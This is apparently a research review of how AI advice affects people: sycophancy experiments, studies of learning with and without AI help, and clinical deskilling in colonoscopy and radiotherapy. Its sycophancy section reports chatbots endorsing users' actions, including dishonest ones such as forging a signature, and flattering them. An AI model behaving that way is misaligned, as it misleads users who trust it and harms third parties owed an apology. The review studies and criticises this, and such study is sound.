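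All of this evidence relies on what people said they did. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) instead studied a decision with money at stake. Participants could win £97 in a lottery and decided how much of it to keep and how much to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. They preferred an AI's advice to another person's, but neither changed their decisions. The AI was told only to discuss the donation decision and stay on topic, whereas the AI fundraiser in the persuasion experiments, which did increase donations, asked people to give. People also pay some attention to reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified.

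Luettgau and colleagues' participants received mostly sound advice. A filter trained on the judgments of clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors checked every reply before participants saw it, and the researchers reviewed the ones it flagged. They judged 0.09% of replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply.

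The trial found no sign that personal advice had a lasting benefit over talking about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference on a combined well-being score was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. People who followed the advice improved more than those who did not, but the same was true of people who followed tips about their hobbies. This may be because people who are ready to change something both take advice and feel better.

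The trial did not find harm either. Between 6% and 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short tests for depression or anxiety, and the rates were similar whatever they had talked about. Because every participant talked to a chatbot, the trial cannot show how they would have done if they had talked to a friend or received no advice.

Many people have no good adviser. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) compared single replies to questions about well-being and found that leading models gave better advice than people answering online. The same study warns that people may stop asking each other for advice, which it calls an intimate and bonding experience, and recommends that chatbots suggest talking to someone where appropriate. Anthropic's appendix to *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) adds that users' language became slightly more positive during conversations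 about personal matters, though a chatbot that told everyone they were right could probably produce the same change.

### Flattery and the unsent apology

In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, the chatbot's overall sycophancy did not predict whether people followed its advice, although flattery did in an exploratory analysis. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, using people in a quarrel. A question such as whether the user was wrong to leave a friend off a guest list has no established correct answer, so the researchers measured whether the chatbot's replies endorsed what the user had done.

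In tests of 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. When users described harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed them in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who is at fault in a dispute, all from people the forum had found to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. But they had to choose between two verdicts, so random answers would have sided with the poster about 50% of the time. This shows that the models often disagreed with the forum, but the comparison on ordinary advice is better evidence that they lean towards the user.

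Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in one of four disputes and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour.

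| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 (−28%) |
| Imagined dispute, labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 (−21%) |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 (−10%) |

The figures show the sycophantic reply minus the critical one. The effect was smallest for real conflicts, where people knew the history and had presumably already partly made up their minds. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a detectable difference to these two ratings, although people trusted the same words less when they were attributed to an AI rather than a human. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

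Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and said they were more likely to use it again. Many called it objective or fair. In an exploratory analysis, its replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which might explain why participants became less willing to apologise.

The live experiment didn't include an even-handed adviser, so we can't tell how one would have done. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint explains that one version of GPT-4o was told to treat the user's behaviour as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The supportive version was realistic, since it endorsed people about as often as commercial chatbots do, but the critical version condemned everybody. Some of the difference may come from people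 whom the critical version persuaded to apologise.

This matters more for the real conflicts than for the imagined ones. A crowd had judged the imagined characters to be in the wrong, so an apology was plausibly the better outcome. The participants' own disputes had no such check, and some participants may have owed no apology. The study also measured intentions immediately afterwards and did not follow up on whether anyone acted on them.

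Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline and say that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. A later series of experiments, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), included one. Because language models lean towards sycophancy, the researchers produced the neutral replies in two steps. GPT-4o first wrote a reply without instructions to take a side, and a second request to a model then removed any remaining praise or validation. The sycophantic version made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time. That outcome differs from willingness to apologise, but the two findings are consistent.

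### Whether sycophancy counts as success

People rate sycophantic responses highly, trust them and come back for more, so sycophancy counts as a success when measured by user preference. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) places it among harms from systems that perform as designed and optimise the objectives they were given. The paper also points out that the harm can fall on a third party who never used the system, such as a friend still waiting for an apology. That person doesn't rate the responses, so user ratings don't capture the harm to them.

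People ask for advice largely to get an outside view, so a reply that repeats their own view with added confidence fails as advice and may leave them worse off than not asking. Developers who write down a standard tend to agree. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), describes checking whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. By that test, it found sycophancy in 9% of conversations seeking guidance, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered people too much.

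Sycophantic advice seems better classified as a failure of advice, because it does less harm as the system improves. The algebra student's trouble grows as the chatbot's answers get better, whereas better advice about a quarrel does less damage, since a wiser adviser would ask what the friend thought. Sycophancy is therefore an ordinary error, though an unusual one because the people it misleads reward it. The training succeeded only in the sense that it produced the kind of advice that was rated highly.

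In practice, the classification means that testers can find sycophancy by reading replies, as Cheng and colleagues and Anthropic both did, and that developers can reduce it without withholding anything useful. Cheng's team found that even making a model begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical (Stanford, 2026).

But an assistant that doesn't flatter could still write the shy man's messages. It could tell him that his third draft was dull and then supply a better one. He would have more reason to let it speak for him as it became more honest and perceptive. Anthropic calls reducing sycophancy "necessary but not sufficient" because users hand over decisions voluntarily and Claude goes along with it.

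## AI help and the learner's own ability

The shy man with the well-judged messages may not mind that he never learns to write his own, but students, apprentices and junior programmers usually do their work partly to learn how to do it. Researchers study whether AI help interferes with this learning through withdrawal tests, in which they take the AI away and measure how well people manage alone. Most participants in these experiments were learning something new or practising something they had barely mastered, so the worry is that a skill never forms.

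### Twelve fractions with help, three without

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three withdrawal tests with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. The early problems took one step, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and the later ones up to three, such as (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10).

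The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to have GPT-5 as an assistant in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had already given the assistant each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right number at once. They then removed the assistant without warning, and these participants did the last three problems alone. The control group did all 15 without help.

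Participants could skip problems. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. The flat pay also gave participants little reason to learn about fractions.

People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the controls, and skipped more of them. But the researchers admit that this comparison is flawed. To leave out people who could not do basic fractions, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, a check that someone in the AI group could pass by copying the assistant's answers. Together with a simple attention check, this rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions from the start.

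The second experiment corrected this. Its 667 participants first solved three easy problems without help, and the researchers used those results to decide whom to exclude. They excluded 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. They also gave the controls a sidebar showing solutions the controls had already seen, and removed it before the last three problems so that both groups lost something.

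| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group / controls | Skipped: AI group / controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, repaired | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (95% interval roughly 1 to 12), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The second experiment gives the better estimate of the size of the effect on fractions.

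In the third experiment, participants answered five reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test, with or without the assistant. They then answered three more alone. The AI group did worse on these three and skipped more of them, although skips included any answer given within five seconds. Overall, the evidence that people did worse once the AI was taken away is fairly consistent, but the evidence that they gave up more easily is weaker.

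The assistant had the correct solutions, so its mistakes can't explain the results. The most likely explanation is that the control group had practised on a dozen problems, while many people in the AI group had practised on very few. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. Some participants may also have been annoyed at losing a useful tool, which is hardly comparable to losing a sidebar of old solutions. Because the test came right after the AI was removed, the experiments can't show whether participants had a lasting gap in learning or were just reluctant for a few minutes.

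### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the controls.

This result may not be a sound basis for advising learners, because participants chose how to use the assistant. People who wanted to finish quickly would tend both to ask for answers and to put less effort into the last three problems. The groups scored similarly on the opening problems, but three easy problems are a poor measure of motivation.

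The remaining 12%, who said they had not used the assistant at all, show how strong this self-selection can be. They solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the controls, although neither group had any help. The assistant can't have taught them fractions, so they were presumably keener or more able. Similar differences could explain much of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

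*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) came a step closer to a causal test by varying the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when help cost less. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, and worse than their earlier assisted scores would have predicted. However, participants still chose whether to ask, so the comparison between those who did and those who didn't has the same weakness.

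### Developers learning a new library

Software developers constantly have to learn new libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, and gave 26 of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant. Both researchers worked with Anthropic, which sells such assistants.

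Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. Both groups had instructions and web search, and the assistant could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts behind Trio, reading code and finding errors in it. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had told them to work as fast as they could.

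The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the controls 67%, according to Anthropic. Both publications call this a 17% difference, meaning 17 percentage points, though the AI group's score was about a quarter lower than the controls'. The 17-point figure may be slightly too high, because the paper gives the gap as 4.15 out of 27 quiz points, or 15%, and Anthropic's chart shows the controls at about 65%. The estimate is also rough because the study had so few people, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 27 percentage points.

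In return, the AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, which was not a statistically significant difference. The saving was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The largest gap was on questions about finding errors. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical developer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing those errors taught the group without AI how Trio works. This is plausible, since some of the error messages concerned concepts in the quiz, but the researchers did not test this by varying the number of errors.

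They also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
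| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the developers without AI, and took no longer. But each group is tiny, and Anthropic acknowledges that the patterns don't establish cause. For example, someone may ask an assistant to fix the same program ten times because she never understood it. Participants who typed out the AI's code by hand had no noticeable advantage over those who pasted it.

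### A tutor that holds back the answer

To find out whether hints are better than answers, researchers have to decide which students get which. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) did this with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The study appeared in *PNAS* in 2025, and an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the method.

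The students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each one, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam with problems much like the ones they had just practised. Both parts counted towards their grades. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising:

- with books and notes only;
- with GPT Base, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 in a chat window similar to ChatGPT;
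- with GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the teachers' solutions, a list of common mistakes and instructions to give hints and never the full solution.

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. But students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower in the exam than those who had used only books. The 17% is a relative difference, unlike the figure for the developers. Their average was about 5 points lower out of 100, at 27 compared with 32.

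Students who had practised with GPT Tutor did about as well as the control group. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly warns against reading this as a gain in learning. The hints removed the harm, but despite their successful practice, the students were no better than the control group at solving problems alone.

Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor gave hints and had the correct solutions. When the researchers asked GPT Base the students' most common question, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors might have misled students, in which case the harm would come from an ordinary failure.

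Bastani and colleagues tested whether students had absorbed GPT Base's faulty reasoning, which should have made them do especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong. Its errors in logic lowered practice scores, as copying would, but had no detectable effect on scores for the matching exam problems. The researchers conclude that students mostly copied the answers without engaging with them. The students' messages fit this conclusion, since those with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer, while many of those with GPT Tutor began offering their own attempts.

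This also shows a limit to the rough check for harm from success, since students did not go back to their textbooks even though GPT Base gave many wrong answers. Correct answers can keep students from practicing, as in the fraction experiments, and so can wrong answers if students don't notice the errors.

Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. A developer who relied on these students' preference signals would have had no warning that GPT Base harmed their learning.

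*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) identifies six experiments, including the Turkish one, that randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same AI tool. In four of them, learners steered towards doing their own thinking scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. The methods included written guidance, a fixed sequence of prompts and a requirement to take notes. In one of the other two, students learned no more from a tutor designed to guide them than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, students given written guidance pasted in fewer questions but didn't score higher on the exam. These experiments are better evidence than comparisons of self-selected groups that the way AI helps learners matters, although a hint-giving design clearly doesn't always work.

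### Trials in which AI improved learning

Contractor and Reyes also ran their own experiment, in which ordinary ChatGPT helped. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI. All the students then took a test without AI, and about a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, again without it.

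Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 standard deviations) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21). The later difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). Some students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, which might explain about a fifth of the group's advantage on that test, but nobody did in the second session.

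To explain how one chatbot can both help and hinder, Contractor and Reyes propose a model. In simplified form,

change in knowledge = *T* − *m* × (*D* + *L*)

where *T* is what a student gains from the AI's explanations if she writes the essay herself. The value of *m* is 1 if she has the AI write it and 0 if she doesn't. *D* is the learning she misses by not doing the work. *L* is the part of the tutoring gain that she loses because, with the essay taken care of, she has less reason to read carefully. Someone who only asks for explanations gains *T*, while someone who delegates the essay may end up knowing less than she would have without AI.

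The essay results fit the model. Some students had ChatGPT write their first essay, and graders rated those essays 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's. A week later, without AI, the same students wrote slightly worse essays than the control group. But only about half a dozen students used ChatGPT this way, and they chose to do so. Most of the undergraduates who used AI asked mainly for explanations.

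That may be why the result differs from the Turkish one. The kind of learning may matter as well. A clear explanation can teach someone what gene editing is, but solving equations takes practice, which an explanation doesn't provide. Incentives are a less convincing reason for the difference. The Middlebury students could win money for correct answers and the fraction solvers could not, but the Turkish students copied even though their exams counted towards their grades.

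Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain in test scores of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. The studies mix ordinary chatbots with specially designed tutors and compare them with different alternatives, so the average doesn't predict how any particular product will affect scores. But it is evidence against the view that AI generally harms learning.

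Specially built AI tutors have done well even against good teaching. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* describes an experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which physics undergraduates learned more from an AI tutor than from classes built around active participation, at least when tested immediately. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found equivalent gains, defined as gains that differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The study could therefore have missed a modest advantage for either side.

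### Whole terms and years

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or weeks. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports on one of the longer follow-ups, an experiment by Barcaui with 120 people. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the control group on a surprise test 45 days later, so the damage can evidently last beyond the first few minutes without the tool.

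The largest trial over full terms, by contrast, found that AI tools improved learning. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. University teachers designed AI tools for their own courses, such as coaches that answered with questions and simulated clients for students to interview. Most tools required students to attempt a problem before they saw an answer. The researchers randomly chose which classes would get the tools immediately and which would wait a term, then compared each class's exam results with its results from earlier years.

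The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations in an analysis of individual students and by 0.26 in an analysis of whole classes. Both estimates are imprecise, with intervals that run from nearly zero to more than half a standard deviation. But even 0.26 would be a large effect, since the median effect in a review of trials in schools was 0.10.

Students in the waiting classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots at home. If so, the trial compares teacher-designed tools with whatever students did on their own, rather than AI with no AI. The tools also came with extra practice and the attention of a teacher who had just rethought the course. When asked what they valued most, 49% of the students who answered mentioned practice and exam preparation. The trial shows that a teacher can use AI to improve a course, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement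 required AI.

Despite the improvement, course evaluations showed slightly lower satisfaction in the classes with the tools, though the difference was not significant. As with the Turkish students, learners' reported satisfaction did not show how much they had learned.

A smaller trial supports the idea that design matters. According to the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Chung and Bastani gave all their students the same AI tutor but chose the order of the practice problems individually for some of them. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others on the final exam.

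Studies of ordinary use over years are less encouraging, but they weren't randomised. Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. According to the summary in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), they estimated that adopting AI raised homework scores and lowered closed-book exam scores. Contractor and Reyes add that the loss was concentrated among the students who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as their classmates did just as well in exams. We would expect this pattern if lost practice lowers exam scores, although students who rush their homework may differ in other ways.

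*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students on a commercial mathematics platform spent less time studying and learned less in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. The analysis covers millions of interactions and uses differences in how easily AI could do the problems and how closely students were supervised.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so the study relied on signs of it, such as more problems solved at the first attempt. Among ordinary users, each standard deviation increase in these signs went with slightly slower improvement, by about 6% of the average gain. There was no clear link among people who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. The measure is crude, because good programmers also solve problems at the first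 attempt.

Using AI at work sometimes seems to teach people. Yao describes a call centre where staff who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. Autor and colleagues ran a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. Senior lawyers who had drafted with AI did better than the control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers who had used AI showed no average gain, but they were more likely than those in the control group to do either well or badly. The researchers suggest that AI sped up learning for some junior lawyers and replaced it for others.

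### Skills that people may no longer need

A developer whose AI assistant is always available may not need to remember how Trio works, just as some students will never need to solve another quadratic equation. A test without AI would then measure a skill that is of little use to the developer. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that calculators reduced the need for arithmetic and that typing reduced the need for handwriting.

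They reply that ChatGPT covers a much broader range of intellectual skills and, unlike a calculator, often makes mistakes. The second point is weaker now, because newer models are far more reliable at school mathematics than the one that was right half the time. It still applies to work at the limits of what a model can do, where Yao argues that human skill matters most because only an expert can catch the errors.

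Shen and Tamkin partly anticipated the objection. They left writing code out of their quiz, since an AI can easily correct syntax errors, and tested the skills a person needs to supervise AI-written code. However, they did not observe anyone supervising it. A more direct test would give both groups the AI and see which group noticed more of its mistakes.

Liu and colleagues reply differently, arguing that some skills help people learn others. A calculator can add fractions, but a child who never understood them will struggle with algebra. This argument applies even if the AI makes no mistakes, and it is strongest for schoolchildren, who can't yet know which subjects they will need. But none of the three experiments followed anyone from fractions to algebra, and the participants were online workers, many of whom will never take another mathematics course.

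A developer who needs the Python library Trio for one afternoon loses little by letting an AI assistant write the code. If she has to maintain the program for the next three years, it may be worth spending that afternoon working through the error messages herself.

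## Clinical AI and the skills of experienced clinicians

Doctors with decades of practice learned their work without AI. If their unaided work gets worse after they start using AI, that is the deskilling Bainbridge expected in operators who stop practising. The most direct evidence on whether this happens in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube.

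### Why doctors count adenomas

Colonoscopy can prevent cancer because the doctor, called an endoscopist, finds and removes adenomas, which are growths that may become cancerous. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma.

The rate matters to patients because a missed adenoma can turn into cancer before the next examination. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* cites a large study in which each additional percentage point in the rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of these interval cancers. *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic* cites Polish data in which patients whose endoscopist had a rate below 11% had about 11 times the risk of those whose endoscopist had a rate of 20% or more. The 95% confidence interval is 1.4 to 87, so the increase in risk is much more certain than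 its size. European standards call for a rate of at least 25% in screening, and American standards call for 35%.

A higher adenoma detection rate doesn't always mean less cancer. Healio (2025) reports a Polish study in which patients had less cancer if their doctor's rate had risen from below 26%, but not if it had started higher. AI may also weaken the link between the rate and cancer. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, argue that the rate probably predicts cancer because it reflects how carefully a doctor inspects the bowel. Software that points out tiny adenomas already on the screen raises the rate without making the inspection more thorough.

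### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

This software marks suspected polyps on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which the software raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. They wanted to know how doctors who regularly used it performed when it was off.

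Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre to allow for doctors getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

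Their unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved. With AI on, the rate was 25.3% (186 of 734). Unassisted colonoscopies found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy).

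In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the software arrived. This left the centres with room for more patients from the waiting list, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. People who had been waiting may have had fewer adenomas than the earlier patients. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

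The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops, with one falling 12 percentage points from 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean. A centre that has just had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three, with or without AI.

The detection rate with AI, 25.3%, was also puzzlingly low. The same device raised detection by about a fifth in an earlier trial, so if only the doctors' unassisted skill had changed, the rate with AI should have been about 34% (28.4 × 1.2). A change in patients would explain why both rates were low, but the device may have helped less than in the earlier trial, or the doctors may have searched less carefully even when it was on.

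Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over 28 years. The researchers say that experienced endoscopists' skills would be unlikely to change much in that time, although they say this to rule out other effects of time. They suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less when AI was helping to detect polyps. If they are right, the doctors had lost a habit of attention more than an ability, and they might regain it quickly.

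The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* quotes a commentary by Omer Ahmad of University College London, who calls the study "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling. In a later reply to letters about the paper, Budzyń and colleagues more cautiously describe their work as hypothesis-generating, which seems right.

### What happened when Norwegian doctors lost the AI

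Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to testing what happens when AI is withdrawn. Yuichi Mori was also the senior researcher on the Polish study, so the two studies do not come from rival groups. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. They did 5,013 in all.

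The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than using the adenoma detection rate. This measure needs no laboratory confirmation but depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (100–1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

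Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three declined. The less experienced group's apparent gain of 4 points after losing the AI almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. There is therefore no good evidence that using the AI led to lasting improvement in their skills.

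The Norwegian result is reassuring but does not rule out the Polish one. Judging from the raw counts, the change for the experienced doctors could be anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 3. The Polish rate also includes adenomas of any size, whereas the Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest polyps, so it would not change if a doctor began to miss only tiny adenomas.

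Pedersen and colleagues also point out that when researchers measured the doctors' unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of attention may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI.

The experienced Norwegians also detected no more polyps with the AI than without it, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors have little reason to rely on a tool that gives them little help, so for this group the trial is a weak test of whether AI causes harm by working well.

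### Three years at a Japanese hospital

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers matched similar patients from the two kinds of room and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists, none of them novices.

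The researchers tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that shows whether a doctor's results are rising or falling over time. In rooms without AI, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, while those who started lower showed no significant change.

This test is longer than the other two, and it measures unassisted work. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss caused by AI. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomes the findings but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

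In the same data, Henry and East noticed that doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients in the rooms without AI and 0.7% in the rooms with it. Doctors also found more large adenomas without AI. Henry and East suggest that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team answers that the numbers are small, with 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it. (Thirty-one would be 1.3% of the matched patients, not 1.8%, so one of the figures is presumably wrong.) The team adds that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so a doctor would hardly need software to see them. It thinks it more likely that the patients in the two kinds of room differed in some way the matching missed.

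### The gain with AI in American veterans' hospitals

The largest study instead measured how the availability of AI devices affected adenoma detection. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee et al., 2026) compared 42 randomly chosen facilities of the US Veterans Health Administration that received the devices with 97 that did not, using data from more than 334,000 colonoscopies.

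Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, so the trends differed by 4.9 percentage points. Even doctors who had started with very high rates improved. The researchers did not know which procedures at the AI facilities had used the device, so they could not measure how well those doctors worked without it. They say the effect on deskilling "remains undetermined".

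In the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues suggested that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison group had also been using it, and so did worse than usual without it. The veterans' comparison largely avoids this problem because the control facilities didn't have the devices. It suggests that AI can raise detection above what doctors achieved before they had it.

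| Study | Measures unassisted work? | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Yes, while doctors still used AI on other days | Adenoma detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Yes, after the AI had gone | No significant change |
| Okumura and colleagues | Yes, in rooms without AI over three years | No decline |
| Dominitz and colleagues | No | Adenoma detection rose by 4.2 points with AI available and fell by 0.7 without |

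It is less clear whether finding the extra adenomas leads to fewer cancers. The veterans' study could not determine how many of them were advanced. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes an analysis of American health records in which interval cancer was nearly half as common with AI as in earlier practice. But according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* (2026), the analysis compared 2022–2025 with 2015–2019, making it another before-and-after design, over a much longer period than the Polish one. That design is at least as strong a reason to discount this improvement as it is to discount the Polish drop.

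### Radiotherapy planners who felt their skills fading

Radiotherapy planners decide how to direct radiation so that it destroys a tumour and spares the healthy tissue around it. Several different plans for the same patient may all be sound, so planning has no performance measure as simple as the one used in colonoscopy. In the hospital system that Ehsan and colleagues studied for a year, AI drafted a plan and clinicians adjusted or approved it.

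The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists (who draw up the plans) and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and sat in on 52 sessions in which clinicians thought aloud as they worked. The AI sped up planning by 15% and slightly improved the plans. One dosimetrist who used to draft three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. An oncologist said that when a plan was wrong, he sensed it less often than before.

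Ehsan and colleagues call such changes "asymptomatic", after diseases that do damage before the patient feels ill. The plans stayed within acceptable limits, and one administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" The researchers argue that small changes in behaviour can become chronic harms, such as slower manual work and less confidence in one's own judgment. Eventually, they say, specialists may feel like interchangeable supervisors of a machine.

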